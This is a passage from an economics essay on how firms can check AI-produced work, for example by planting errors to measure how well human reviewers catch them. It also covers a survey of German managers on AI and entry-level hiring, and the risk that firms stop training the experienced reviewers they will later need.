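Some results, such as a Lean proof or a tax refund, are easy to check. When results come in late, as with a treatment or an investment, a firm can record the system's decisions and compare them with what happened. It can also have a second AI system look for errors, but this helps less because, as Kim and colleagues found, models tend to choose the same wrong answer.

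Firms can also test the people who review AI work. Airport security software adds pictures of weapons to some of the bags on the screen and records whether the operator notices. Suppose a firm similarly plants 20 errors in a large batch of AI work, and the reviewer finds 12 of them along with 30 genuine errors. She seems to catch 60% of errors, so the batch probably contained about 50 genuine ones (30 / 0.6), of which about 20 remain. The estimate assumes that genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones. This is least likely to be true of the mistakes that matter most here, the ones nobody in the firm would have thought to plant.

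Managers seem to expect human review to remain important. Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in the summer of 2026 and asked each to imagine needing more staff for either standardised or complex entry-level work. Managers who imagined complex work were less willing to use AI instead of hiring, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale, and put slightly more weight on human review of the AI's output, by 0.15 points. The scenario was hypothetical, and a firm under pressure to cut costs may behave differently.

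The same managers expected AI to reduce hiring over the next two years, more for beginners than for experienced staff. Among large firms in the information sector, 43% expected to hire fewer beginners because of AI. Firms with falling revenue were also more likely to expect cuts, so some managers may be attributing cuts to AI that they would have made anyway.

If firms stop hiring beginners, there may be nobody left to become the experienced reviewers they still want. Lambert and Schindler's formula shows when a firm would keep hiring beginners on its own. Suppose AI does the routine work that helped to pay for the junior in the earlier example, so she now costs the firm $25,000 a year more than she produces. With λ back at 0.2, her value falls from $25,000 to −$12,500, and the firm won't hire her. But if reviewing AI's work makes a senior worth $150,000 instead of $100,000, the junior's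 value rises to $12,500, and the firm will hire her.

A shortage of experts would tend to correct itself if firms expected it in time and could keep the people they trained. Many can't keep them, because a competitor can hire a trained senior without having paid for the training. Firms may also expect that AI's work will no longer need human review by the time today's beginners are ready to do it, which gives them little reason to train anyone. If they are wrong, training the experts they lack will take years.
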